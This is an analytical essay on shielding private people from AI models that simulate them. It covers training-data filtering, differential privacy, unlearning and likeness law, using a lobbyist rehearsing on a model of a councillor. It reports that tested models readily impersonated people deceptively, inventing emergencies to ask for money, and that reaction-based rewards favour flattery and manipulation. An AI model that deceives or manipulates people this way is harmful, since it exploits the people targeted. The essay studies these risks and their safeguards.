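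Removing duplicates from the training data mainly affects famous people. A senator's speech may appear there hundreds of times, which makes it easier for a model to memorize. A post by Pruitt about potholes probably appears only once, so removing duplicates would not affect it.

Developers can also remove a whole subject from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch, some without texts related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a small classifier to restore harmless documents in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

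The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about the removed subject and about as well on everything else. They also remained substantially resistant when O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning them on 300 million tokens of relevant text. But filtering didn't help when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, and the property company can put Pruitt's posts in the prompt itself.

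The resistance to fine-tuning probably wouldn't carry over to Pruitt either. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. The reason her father's shop closed is knowledge of the first kind. Continuing a text in somebody's voice is a much more general ability, which a model can learn from almost anything people have written. A developer could remove every mention of Pruitt and still produce a model that imitates her well once it has her posts.

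Restoring the biology was also expensive. O'Brien and colleagues say the dataset they used and its companion tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and they expect a shortage of good data to hold back many attackers. By contrast, the company can download Pruitt's posts for free.

A more radical choice is to train with little or no human data. Kumar and Garrabrant expect that an AI system trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. They think developers should decide early whether a system will model people, because this should be done either very well or not at all. A system that doesn't model people would be useless to the lobbyist and to nearly everyone else who uses a chatbot. Training on text written by another language model wouldn't avoid the problem, since that model learned from people.

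### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one part of a dataset can change the result of a computation. Language model developers mostly use versions that protect single pieces of text. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies a stronger version that protects everything one person wrote, which is what Pruitt would need.

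Let D be a set of training data that includes all of Pruitt's posts, and let D′ be the same data without them. M is the training procedure. It involves some randomness, so M(D) could turn out to be any of many slightly different models. The procedure is differentially private at the level of a person if, for every two datasets that differ by one person's data and every set S of possible models,

P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) in S] + δ

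The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

For example, let S be all the models that would complete "Joan Pruitt's father closed his shop because of" with "gambling debts". Suppose training without her posts produces such a model 1% of the time, by coincidence. If ε is 1, then e^ε is about 2.72, so training with her posts can produce one at most about 2.7% of the time, ignoring δ. This holds even if she mentioned the debts in a hundred posts.

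The same rule limits how much her data can improve a model's predictions about her. If a model trained without her posts mispredicts 40% of her answers on average, a model trained with her posts will still mispredict at least 40%/e^ε of them on average.

| ε | e^ε | Highest chance of an outcome that has a 1% chance without her data | Highest accuracy on her answers if it is 60% without her data |
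|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1% | 64% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% | 85% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 7.4% | 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit | No useful limit |

The last column gives an approximate upper limit on the individuation a model can get from training. A real model may stay far below that limit, but a developer who wanted the formal guarantee alone to prevent an emulation would need a very small ε.

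To provide this protection, one of the methods that Chua and colleagues tested changes how the model learns. At each step, the procedure picks *n* people at random and calculates, for each person *i*, the adjustment g_i to the model's numbers that would best fit a sample of that person's texts. It shrinks any adjustment that is longer than a fixed limit C, then adds random noise in proportion to C:

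adjustment to the model = (1/n) × (sum of the shrunken g_i + noise)

However much Pruitt has written, her posts can't change the model by more than C in one training step, and the noise helps to hide a change of that size.

The noise also makes the model worse. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, old model, on emails from the energy company Enron, treating each sender as one person. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. With up to ten emails per sender and no privacy protection, perplexity was 19.5. The method described above raised it to about 30 with an ε of 8 and 34 with an ε of 1. A second method had similar results.

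Google has pretrained an entire model with differential privacy, but the guarantee covers individual passages rather than people. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained at an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Given the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, the model never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. The protection reduced its capability to about that of unprotected models from five years earlier. It scored 11% on a trivia test, compared with 40% for an unprotected Google model of the same size.

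A guarantee for each passage protects Pruitt much less than it does somebody who has posted once. By the simplest calculation, if a person's writing fills *k* sequences, the guarantee weakens from ε to *k*ε, and δ grows even faster. With VaultGemma's values, δ exceeds 1 at thirteen sequences, so the guarantee no longer provides any protection. Prolific writers are still the least protected under tighter calculations.

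Protecting a whole person also requires a record of who wrote each post, which a developer might want to delete for privacy. The training procedure can limit the combined influence of Pruitt's posts only if they are labeled as Pruitt's. One of the datasets that Chua and colleagues used, a collection of book summaries, didn't include authors' names, so they could protect only individual books.

How much protection a "differentially private" model gives depends on the value of ε. According to the blog *Ted is writing things*, Google's models for predicting the next word on a phone keyboard use values from 0.69 to 10.61, depending on the language. The lowest value lets one person's data multiply the chance of an outcome by up to 2, and the highest by up to about 40,000.

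Even a very small ε would not restrict the company's main methods. The lobbyist writes his prompt after training ends, so the posts he includes aren't part of the training data D. The guarantee therefore doesn't limit what the model infers from those posts using skills it learned from millions of other people.

Differential privacy deliberately does not protect against this kind of inference. A study showing that smoking causes cancer reveals something about every smoker, including those who didn't take part. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) considers it a problem for a definition of privacy to count such general knowledge as a violation. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, written by privacy and cryptography experts in a dispute over the US census, takes the same position. Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under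 Differential Privacy Guarantees*, instead investigated how much private information about someone could still be inferred from other people's records. The exemption makes sense for medical research, which would be impossible to publish without it, but it also means that the guarantee doesn't protect Pruitt from the inferences she would most want to prevent.

*Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) applies local differential privacy to prompts, adding randomness to the text without relying on a trusted party to handle the original. This could help Pruitt when she asks a chat assistant for advice about the mill, though it would garble some of what she writes. It wouldn't help when the company writes the prompt, because the company wants her posts intact.

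### Unlearning

Unlearning is an attempt to remove something from a trained model without retraining it. Pruitt might ask a developer to use it to remove everything a model has learned about her.

O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods for suppressing a subject after training. Circuit breaking fine-tunes a model to change the internal activity that texts on the unwanted subject produce, while preserving the activity that other texts produce. On ordinary tests, it worked about as well as filtering. It also made the models bad at answering questions on the subject when the answer was in the prompt, which filtering couldn't do. If a similar method worked for people, it might offer some protection even against an operator who puts the target's posts in the prompt.

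But fine-tuning quickly undid the unlearning, even on Wikipedia text that had nothing to do with biological weapons. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on relevant texts and also put the answer in the prompt, none of their defences worked, alone or in combination. A company that fine-tuned a model on Pruitt's posts might therefore reverse the unlearning without meaning to.

They also tried teaching models false information about the subject during training. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on questions about the subject, perhaps because the false texts still taught them its vocabulary. The experiment didn't involve people, but it is a reason to doubt that Pruitt could protect herself by publishing decoy posts.

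### What training rewards

The training objective can also affect how much a model learns to distinguish one person from another. Suppose a polling firm wants to forecast support for the mill scheme, and 60% of residents favour it. If training rewards the model only for predicting the 60%, working out which residents are in favour won't improve its score, but if training rewards it for matching each resident's answer, it has to use the differences between them. The small model that Park and colleagues fine-tuned to match individual answers became more accurate about individuals.

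A polling firm doesn't need predictions for individuals, but the clinic that simulates Diego's reactions to treatment does. Bonagiri and colleagues warn, however, that an institution may claim to be modelling a group and later use the model as evidence about a particular member.

Rewarding a model for the user's reaction is riskier than rewarding it for accuracy, because rewarding reactions favours whatever produces them, including manipulation. A developer could instead reward an assistant for completing the task, or for how the user rates its advice a month later. Both are slower and more expensive to measure than an immediate rating, and flattery could still improve the later rating.

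### Memory, retrieval and long inputs

A provider could limit how much of a person's writing its system stores or searches. This would do little to stop the property company if the system also accepted long inputs, because the company could enter Pruitt's posts directly. If the four thousand posts average 50 tokens each, they total about 200,000 tokens, which fits into the input of some current models. An input limit low enough to exclude them would also exclude long contracts and medical files.

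Adding stored memories seems to affect what a model says about the target's life more than whether it sounds like her. Shi and colleagues tested models fine-tuned on people's full message histories, with and without a memory system. Acquaintances took the model for the real person in 44% of chats with the memory system and 42% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. But in chats that called for personal knowledge, they rated how human the model seemed at an average of 4.17 out of 7 with the memory system and 3.50 without it. The samples were small, but a lobbyist would care more about the second comparison.

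Retrieval can also work without fine-tuning, as it did in Wellyanto and colleagues' system. They note that commercial assistants now connect to users' message archives, and that the strongest public objection to one such release was that the users' correspondents had never agreed to it. A provider could limit the assistant to messages the user wrote, but half of a conversation is often hard to follow.

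Another option is to add noise to the search. *ScoreShield* (2026) applies differential privacy to the similarity scores that a search program uses to choose documents. In one test, a model from Google's Gemma family answered 46% of questions correctly without retrieval and 55% with it. With noise at an ε of 1 or 10, it answered only about 40% correctly, which is worse than without the documents. At an ε of 100, accuracy recovered to between 52% and 55%, but the privacy guarantee was practically worthless because it depends on e^100, a number with 44 digits. Noise might still suit a hospital that wants to protect records from its own staff, but the company has no reason to add it to its own file on Pruitt.

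### Fine-tuning and open weights

Shi and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model on one person's messages took less than $5 of computing. A company that sells fine-tuning could ask for proof of permission when a dataset consists mostly of one person's writing. That would inconvenience novelists and ghostwriters, and the seller would have to examine its customers' data, which many customers wouldn't like.

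Such checks work only while the model stays on the provider's computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers produced by training), anyone can download and modify them, and nobody can recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that open models are only six to twelve months behind closed ones in ability. They also list benefits of open models, including independent research and less concentration of power. Developers could keep some control over future models by withholding their weights, but the model that Shi and colleagues fine-tuned is already public.

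Filtering has an advantage here, because gaps in a model's knowledge remain when somebody downloads it. Rules about accounts, memory and permitted uses don't.

### Refusals and answers about groups

Providers can train models to refuse to simulate named private people. In 2025, Shi and colleagues found that every model they tested readily complied with requests to impersonate someone deceptively, even inventing an emergency to ask for money. Refusals would stop casual users but would be less effective against an operator with a large collection of the target's writing, because the writing contributes much more to the likeness than the name does. To enforce the rule, the provider would have to recognize from the writing alone that it belongs to a real person who hasn't consented. The provider would also have to decide whether to let people simulate their boss to rehearse asking for a raise.

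A service could also report only group results, such as the average response of twenty simulated residents. This suits market research but not a clinic that needs answers about one patient. Averages can also reveal individual answers. If 50% of the twenty simulated residents support a proposal, and the figure falls to 47.4% (nine of nineteen) when the operator leaves one out, the operator can infer that the omitted resident's model supported it. The service could prevent this by using differential privacy to add noise to the averages.

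### Limits on repeated trials

A limit on the number of drafts an operator can test has to be very strict to protect much against rehearsal, because the gain from choosing the best of several drafts grows slowly as more are tested. If scores follow a bell curve, a lobbyist who may test only ten drafts keeps 61% of the gain he would get from a hundred. With three drafts he keeps about a third.

A loose limit on how many drafts a manipulator can test could even help him. In the invented example where one draft in 200 could trick the model into agreeing, he did best with around fifty drafts. A cap of fifty would keep him from continuing until he found the model's mistakes.

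Limits are also hard to enforce, since a customer can open several accounts or compare many drafts in a single request. A provider could instead look for customers who test many versions of a message on the same simulated person. That would require reading customers' requests, and would also flag advertisers who test slogans on an invented consumer. Logs would at least help an investigator afterwards. Bonagiri and colleagues propose that providers of high-risk systems record where the data came from, what instructions the system received and how people used its output. They also want providers to retire outdated models.

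Feedback from the real target may deserve stricter control than the number of trials, because it shows the operator where the model is wrong. A provider could bar the system that talks to Pruitt from simulating her reactions, and withhold her replies from any system that does simulate her. An assistant restricted this way would learn less about its user. It might still remember that she dislikes long answers but discard the record of what changed her mind about the traffic study. It isn't always clear what to discard, since knowing that she responds well to blunt criticism would help both a good adviser and a manipulator.

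### Private people and famous ones

The table compares these choices by the route they affect. The entries for limits on use assume that the provider runs the model and can enforce its rules. Several of these entries are judgments rather than measured results.

| Choice | Pretraining | Prompt | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing names and author links | Weakens | No effect | No effect | No effect | Worse answers about public life |
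| Filtering out a person | Nearly closes | No effect | No effect | Little effect | Lost facts, including about namesakes |
| Person-level differential privacy in pretraining | Weakens, depending on ε | No effect | No effect | No effect | A less capable model |
| Unlearning | Weakens | May weaken | May weaken | Fails easily | Side effects that are hard to test for |
| Training without human data | Closes | Closes | Closes | Nearly closes | No useful chatbot |
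| Limits on memory and retrieval | No effect | No effect | Weakens | No effect | A more forgetful assistant |
| Checks on customer fine-tuning | No effect | No effect | No effect | Weakens | Inspection of customers' data |
| Refusing to simulate named private people | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Loss of harmless role play |
| Answers only for groups | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | No use for individual care |
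| Strict limits on trials | Weakens rehearsal | Weakens rehearsal | Weakens rehearsal | Weakens rehearsal | Less legitimate testing |

There is good evidence that, for protecting private people, restricting fine-tuning, retrieval and repeated trials matters more than cleaning the pretraining data. Those data probably contain little about a town councillor to remove, and the company can put her posts back through any of the other three routes. The biology experiments also support this, since filtered models answered well once the information was in the prompt. For famous people, cleaning the pretraining data might matter more than the other restrictions.

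The claim about famous people is more doubtful. When Helm and colleagues had a model imitate members of Congress, adding one similar old post improved the likeness about three times as much as adding the name, even for these public figures. The exact ratio means little, because the post hinted at the topic and the test measured resemblance rather than responses to persuasion. Still, the result suggests that limiting what operators can add would also protect a senator more than removing her name.

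The claim could be right for a few very famous people, such as an author whose collected works a model has largely memorized, because an operator might have little to add. But removing the author from pretraining would also remove much literary history, and anyone with her books could supply them again. Limits on trials would protect her as they would protect Pruitt. Cleaning the data does more for famous people than for private ones, but there is no good evidence that it usually does more for famous people than restricting use does.

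Restrictions on use can't be enforced once a model is open, so cleaning the data would then help the senator more than any rule in a provider's terms of service, though it would still do little for Pruitt. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that safeguards inside products are insufficient if outsiders can build shadow twins of people from data that already exist about them. Pruitt's four thousand posts are public, and a model that can imitate her from them is free to download.

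## Does agreeing to share data mean agreeing to be modelled, and what does the law protect?

Joan Pruitt published her four thousand posts publicly, and the property company has read them. The company may be able to wrong her even before its lobbyist starts talking to her. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that new ways of analysing information can threaten privacy, just as new ways of collecting it can. They imagine an AI system that works out from ordinary photographs what a clothed person looks like naked, and another that builds a detailed, accurate model of someone's inner thoughts from their public behaviour. They find it conceivable that such a system could violate privacy "merely by thinking", though they offer this tentatively, as one of many propositions they aren't ready to endorse.

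One objection is that people model each other all the time. Pruitt's sister can tell from a text message that Pruitt is annoyed, and Pruitt's fellow councillors guess how she will vote. Negotiators study the other side, and journalists plan follow-up questions for the answers they expect. Before a televised debate, a candidate may practise for days against a colleague who has studied the opponent and plays the part. Few people would say the candidate needs the opponent's permission.

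### When is it wrong to model someone?

Accuracy alone doesn't make modelling wrong. Pruitt's sister can probably predict her better than any language model could, and she does nothing wrong by it. Accuracy does make modelling riskier, because an accurate model can reveal what Pruitt has chosen to keep to herself. But inaccurate models can do harm too. Bonagiri and colleagues describe a model that predicts that Diego, the patient with depression, will lose interest in therapy. His clinicians become more guarded with him, he trusts them less, and the prediction comes true.

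Secrecy isn't wrong in itself either. People usually keep their guesses about each other to themselves, and it's better that they do. But secrecy takes away Pruitt's ability to respond. If the lobbyist asks her about her father, she can change the subject. If a simulated conversation goes the same way, he can restart it until he gets a plausible answer to a question that the real Pruitt would have refused.

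The number of people modelled matters more to society than to Pruitt. She is no worse off if the company also models ten thousand other councillors. But studying someone closely used to be too expensive to do to most people, and cheap models remove that protection from all of them at once.

Unequal power explains more of the difference between Pruitt's case and debate practice. Both candidates in a debate can practise against a stand-in, but in Pruitt's case only the company has a model. Inequality isn't the only concern, though, because the weaker party can also misuse a model. Few people would object if a tenant rehearsed a request for repairs on a model of her landlord, but people would object if she used it to learn how to exploit his grief for his wife.

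Suppose no computer is involved, and Pruitt's sister spends a week imitating her for the lobbyist, drawing on things Pruitt told her in confidence, so that he can learn what makes Pruitt give in. Most people would say that the sister had betrayed Pruitt even if the lobbyist never used what he learned. So Bostrom and Shulman are probably right that preparation alone can wrong someone. But the wrong here comes from using what Pruitt said in confidence and searching for her weaknesses. A lobbyist who used a model of Pruitt's public posts only to predict her questions about the traffic study would do neither, and would probably wrong her no more than a well-prepared journalist would.

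### What people agree to when they share data

Bonagiri and colleagues argue that agreeing to data processing isn't the same as agreeing to be modelled or simulated. Diego might sign a form that lets his clinic use his records for his care, without understanding that the clinic will also use them to simulate how he would react to treatments nobody has offered him. The simulation produces responses he never gave, and the clinic may then treat them as his views.

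Pruitt has agreed to even less, since she never signed a form. By posting in public, she accepted that strangers would draw conclusions about her, and she can't reasonably ask them not to. But the fact that they don't need her consent doesn't mean she gave it. Someone who consents can limit the purpose and change her mind later, and Pruitt never had the chance to do either. When she wrote her first posts ten years ago, no program could have used them to answer as her.

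Private messages raise a further difficulty because they involve at least two people. Suppose Pruitt's sister wants an AI version of herself to answer her email, and gives it her old messages. Many of them make no sense without Pruitt's replies, so she includes those too, which gives the system years of examples of how Pruitt reacts to someone she trusts. The sister can't consent on Pruitt's behalf. But if every correspondent had a veto, people couldn't write memoirs or show a friend a worrying text. A reasonable compromise would let the sister use the messages to model herself but not Pruitt.

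Sharing a fact also doesn't mean agreeing to share whatever somebody can infer from it. Pruitt may not mind people knowing that her father's shop closed, but she may never have told anyone whether she feels guilty about it. A model that correctly infers that she does exposes something she kept private, and if the inference is wrong, she will struggle to disprove it because people who feel guilty often deny it. Bonagiri and colleagues think people should be able to challenge such inferences without having to prove in technical terms that the model is wrong.

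The dead can't consent to being modelled, and models of them could be used to manipulate the people they leave behind. If the company got hold of letters by Pruitt's late father, it could model him to learn how he used to persuade her. His heirs would have little chance of finding out. The estate of George Carlin, an American comedian who died in 2008, knew about a model trained on five decades of his work only because two podcasters had used it to release an hour-long comedy special in his voice. According to the Prindle Institute's *What Should We Do About AI Identity Theft?*, the estate sued, and the podcasters took the special down and agreed not to use his image, voice or likeness without the estate's approval.

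### Data protection

Pruitt's legal protection depends on where she lives. Suppose first that her town is in the European Union. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable living person, including information they have made public. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates someone, for instance by predicting their preferences or behaviour. A model that predicts Pruitt's reactions fits this definition closely.

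The company therefore needs a legal basis for using her data. Without her consent, it would probably claim a "legitimate interest", which requires that its aim is lawful, that it needs the data to achieve that aim, and that Pruitt's interests and rights don't outweigh its own. Its aim, lobbying a councillor, is lawful. A regulator might well accept a summary of her stated views on planning, but would have good reason to reject a system that tries five hundred ways of getting her to agree. Political opinions have extra protection, with an exception for information that a person has clearly made public herself. That exception applies more clearly to what Pruitt posted than to what a model infers from her posts.

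The company's biggest problem may be its duty to inform Pruitt. An organisation that obtains someone's data from another source must normally tell that person within a month what kinds of data it has, where they came from and what they are for. It is exempt if telling the person would seriously impair the purpose of the processing. To use this exemption, though, the company would have to argue that its plan works only if Pruitt doesn't know about it, which would make the plan look much less legitimate.

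If Pruitt did find out, she could ask for a copy of her data, object to its use, and in many cases have it erased. She also has a right to correct inaccurate data, but using that right might be a mistake. If she told the company that she doesn't soften when people mention closed shops, it could make its model of her more accurate, so having the model deleted would be safer.

The GDPR's special safeguards for automated decisions wouldn't help Pruitt. They apply when a system makes a decision about someone without meaningful human involvement and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The company only wants to influence a decision that Pruitt makes herself. Bonagiri and colleagues point out the same gap for political campaigns that test persuasion strategies on a shadow twin.

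The company might also argue that its model contains only numbers and no information about Pruitt. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed that argument in a December 2024 opinion requested by the Irish regulator. According to PSC Europe's *Processing personal data in AI models*, the Board concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Regulators have to assess case by case the risk that someone could extract personal data, either through a deliberate attack or through ordinary questions. The opinion gives the example of a model fine-tuned on a person's voice recordings to mimic that voice, which can't count as anonymous. A model fine-tuned on Pruitt's posts to imitate her writing is hard to distinguish from that example.

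The general model that the company started from is a less clear case, because its developer may have trained it unlawfully on people's data. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* explains that this shouldn't affect the legality of later use if the developer has made the model anonymous and the later use involves no personal data. The company can't rely on that, because it adds Pruitt's posts itself. Regulators who find an infringement can impose fines, temporarily restrict the processing or order the erasure of unlawfully processed data. But A&O Shearman note that the Board deliberately left profiling, automated decisions and especially sensitive data out of its opinion, so it didn't settle how much an operator may predict about someone.

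The GDPR also doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities. A man who uses ex-skill to imitate his former partner, and never shows the result to anyone, could probably rely on this exemption. The partner would have less legal protection against him than Pruitt has against the company, even though he has years of her private messages.

On paper, then, data protection law does apply to a model that the company uses only in private, but it is hard to prove that the model exists. Pruitt sees only a lobbyist with a traffic study, so she has no reason to ask what data the company has about her, and if she did ask, the company could lie. If the model consists of a prompt and a folder of posts, an employee can delete it in a minute. Even a large fine won't deter the company much if it is unlikely to be caught. Suppose rezoning the mill is worth €3 million to the company and a fine would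 cost it €5 million. If it cares only about money, the fine deters it only when the chance of getting caught is above 60%. At a 2% chance, the expected fine is only €100,000.

### The ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation by AI systems since February 2025. It covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques whose aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the techniques also lead the person to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, someone significant harm.

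Suppose the rehearsals lead the company to send an old customer of Pruitt's father to reminisce with her the evening before the vote. This is manipulation in the ordinary sense, but it may not meet the legal test, because the customer used the technique on Pruitt and the AI system only helped to choose it. A court would have to decide whether the ban covers such planning tools.

A regulator would also have to show that Pruitt would otherwise have voted differently. Persuasion experiments can detect a small effect by comparing thousands of people, but Pruitt votes on the mill only once. Finally, the regulator would have to show that significant harm occurred or was reasonably likely. Harm to residents would count as well as harm to Pruitt, but many residents may like the new flats.

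Another part of Article 5 bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour by exploiting their vulnerabilities. It covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Diego's depression might count as a disability. Pruitt's feelings about her father's shop probably wouldn't qualify, though they may be the easiest way to influence her.

The ban fits the chat assistant that talks to Pruitt every evening better than the lobbyist. The assistant deals with her directly, and its provider may have a record of every conversation. The ban covers effects as well as aims, so the provider couldn't escape it just by showing that nobody at the company cared how she voted. It is still arguable whether the word "purposefully" covers a system that learned to manipulate people by accident.

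In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to assess their most advanced models for four specified risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. The others are cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code's description of harmful manipulation concerns influence on large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". A senator would presumably count as one, but a town councillor probably wouldn't, even if someone stood to gain millions from her vote.

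The code also applies to developers, not to their customers. A developer could test how often its model manipulates the people it talks to, as Google DeepMind did, but this would not show whether customers practise on a simulated person and then approach the real one themselves.

### Likeness and digital replicas

Likeness laws seem a poor fit for Pruitt's case because they concern copies of people that others see or hear. *Illusions of Control* (Binker Cosen, 2026) explains that New York defines a digital replica as a simulation of someone's voice or likeness so close that a layperson couldn't readily tell it from the real thing. California and Illinois also emphasize realism and the risk of confusing an audience, and the US Copyright Office describes replicas as recordings that "realistically but falsely depict an individual". The company's model of Pruitt has no face or voice, and the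 lobbyist knows that it isn't her.

US federal law has similar limits. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish real or AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent in order to harm them. According to Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, it also requires platforms to have a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a report. The NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in April 2025, proposed a national right over digital replicas, but again only of a person's voice or visual likeness.

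American privacy law does little to protect someone like Pruitt. California has one of the country's strongest privacy laws, but it excludes information that people have made public themselves, which would include her posts.

Denmark's proposal to protect people against unauthorised digital imitations has received the most attention in Europe. The government and six opposition parties agreed on it in June 2025, but a general election came before the government introduced a bill. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced Bill L 49 on 8 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Does Owning Your Own Face Need a Law?*. Parliament held the first reading on 22 October and sent the bill to a committee, as RTV Slon's *Danska želi zabraniti AI lažne snimke građana* reports. If parliament passes the bill, the government wants it to take effect on 1 January 2027.

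The bill would generally prohibit anyone from publicly distributing realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance, voice or movements without consent. It would protect everyone, not just celebrities, until 50 years after their death. Satire, parody and political criticism would be exempt, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger others. Whoever distributes an imitation would have to prove that they had consent. Victims could seek compensation and removal in civil proceedings, but the bill would not add criminal penalties.

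The bill wouldn't stop the company from rehearsing on its model, since it doesn't cover all private creation of AI-generated content. It wouldn't cover forged posts in Pruitt's style either, because it protects physical characteristics, not how someone writes or thinks. Enforcement also relies on removing published material. According to a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), the Danish proposal would let people use the EU's rules for removing illegal content from online platforms. The company's model is on its own computer, so a platform would have nothing to remove.

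Other recent efforts have the same focus. Cyprus passed a similar law in March 2026, according to Michael Kyprianou & Co.'s *Can Someone Digitally Copy Your Face And Voice?* (2026). In November, the European Parliament called on the EU to consider amending its Charter of Fundamental Rights to protect identity and likeness against deepfakes, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake era puts likeness in legal spotlight*, but the resolution isn't binding. The Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, has applied to trademark her voice with a four-second recording of herself saying her name, but a trademark would not stop anyone from modelling how she negotiates.

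One reason for this focus on publication is that most harms from generated images of people arise when someone distributes them, according to *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024). The person who makes a fake image knows that it is fake, so it is often less harmful until others see it. This reasoning doesn't apply to rehearsal, because the simulated Pruitt is useful to the lobbyist even though he knows she is fake, and he has no reason to show her to anyone.

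A broader definition could include the company's model. Binker Cosen proposes defining a digital replica as a lasting, reusable system that is tied to a specific person and can produce that person's voice, appearance, behaviour or expressive style without their live involvement. Her definition applies whether or not anyone is deceived. But it would cover many harmless private uses, such as a widow's chatbot of her husband, so a law based on it would need to specify which uses are wrong.

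Giving people ownership of their likeness also has drawbacks, because people who need money can sell what they own. European law has traditionally treated voice and image as personal rights that people can't transfer, but Denmark has modelled its new right on copyright, according to Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026). Bonagiri and colleagues reject the idea of ownership for models of someone's mind, and argue that neither the provider nor the person it depicts should own such a model outright. They would instead give that person enforceable rights over how others use it.

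### Rules for models of the mind

Bonagiri and colleagues want regulation to apply once someone models a person's thinking and acts on the result, even if there has been no formal decision or published imitation. They would count a model as high-risk if it was used for political persuasion, if an institution used it about somebody else, or if the person modelled hadn't meaningfully consented. Any one of these would be enough, and the model of Pruitt meets all three. The model wouldn't have to be accurate, though they note that an accurate model of someone's vulnerabilities may be more dangerous.

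They propose separate consent for collecting data, modelling the person's thinking, simulating their reactions, intervening, acting on their behalf, sharing with third parties and any later use. Their other requirements include purpose limits, protected logs, and ways to challenge and retire the model. The table applies some of these to Diego's clinic and the property company.

| Requirement | Diego's clinic | The property company |
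|---|---|---|
| Separate consent to simulation | Diego can allow tests of treatments but refuse tests of how he would react to his family's involvement | It never asks Pruitt |
| Limits on purpose | His insurer can't use the model to set his premiums | It chooses the purpose itself |
| Logs | A reviewer can check whether a simulation changed his treatment | It can keep no logs or delete them |
| A way to challenge the model | He can object that it doesn't represent him | She doesn't know there is anything to challenge |
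| Retirement | The clinic must stop using an outdated model | It stops when the model is no longer useful |

The requirements suit the clinic because Diego knows who is treating him and the clinic could lose its licence. Even there, a log of every message that upset the simulated Diego would show how to hurt the real one, so it might need as much protection as the model itself. Consent would also mean little if Diego had to give it to get treatment, so Bonagiri and colleagues want people to be able to refuse without losing access to care, work or public services.

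None of this stops an operator who hides the model and is willing to break the law. The most promising approach is to regulate the businesses the operator depends on. If the company buys its model from a software firm that sells models of councillors, the firm has customers, invoices and a reputation, and a regulator could require it to prove that the people it models have consented. The firm's logs would also survive if the company deleted its own. Regulating such firms would make shadow twins harder to buy, but it would not stop an operator who builds a model alone with free software.

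Regulators could also make wrongdoing easier to prove once a hidden model is discovered. The Danish bill would make people who distribute an imitation prove they had consent. A similar rule for rehearsal could require anyone found with a person-specific model of a public official to show what they used it for. Lobbying rules could require firms to declare such models, so that hiding one would be an offence even if nobody could prove it changed a vote. Employees might then be more willing to come forward, as one apparently did with the GoLaxy documents.

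Inspecting private computers would be more effective but much more intrusive. Bostrom and Shulman imagine an AI inspector that could examine everything on a private machine, report only whether illegal activity was taking place, and then discard its memories of the inspection. They were thinking mainly of protecting future digital minds, but such an inspector could also look for shadow twins. Nobody has built one that both the company and the public could trust. The inspector would also have to read many innocent people's files to find a hidden model of Pruitt, and thinking about those files could itself violate their privacy.
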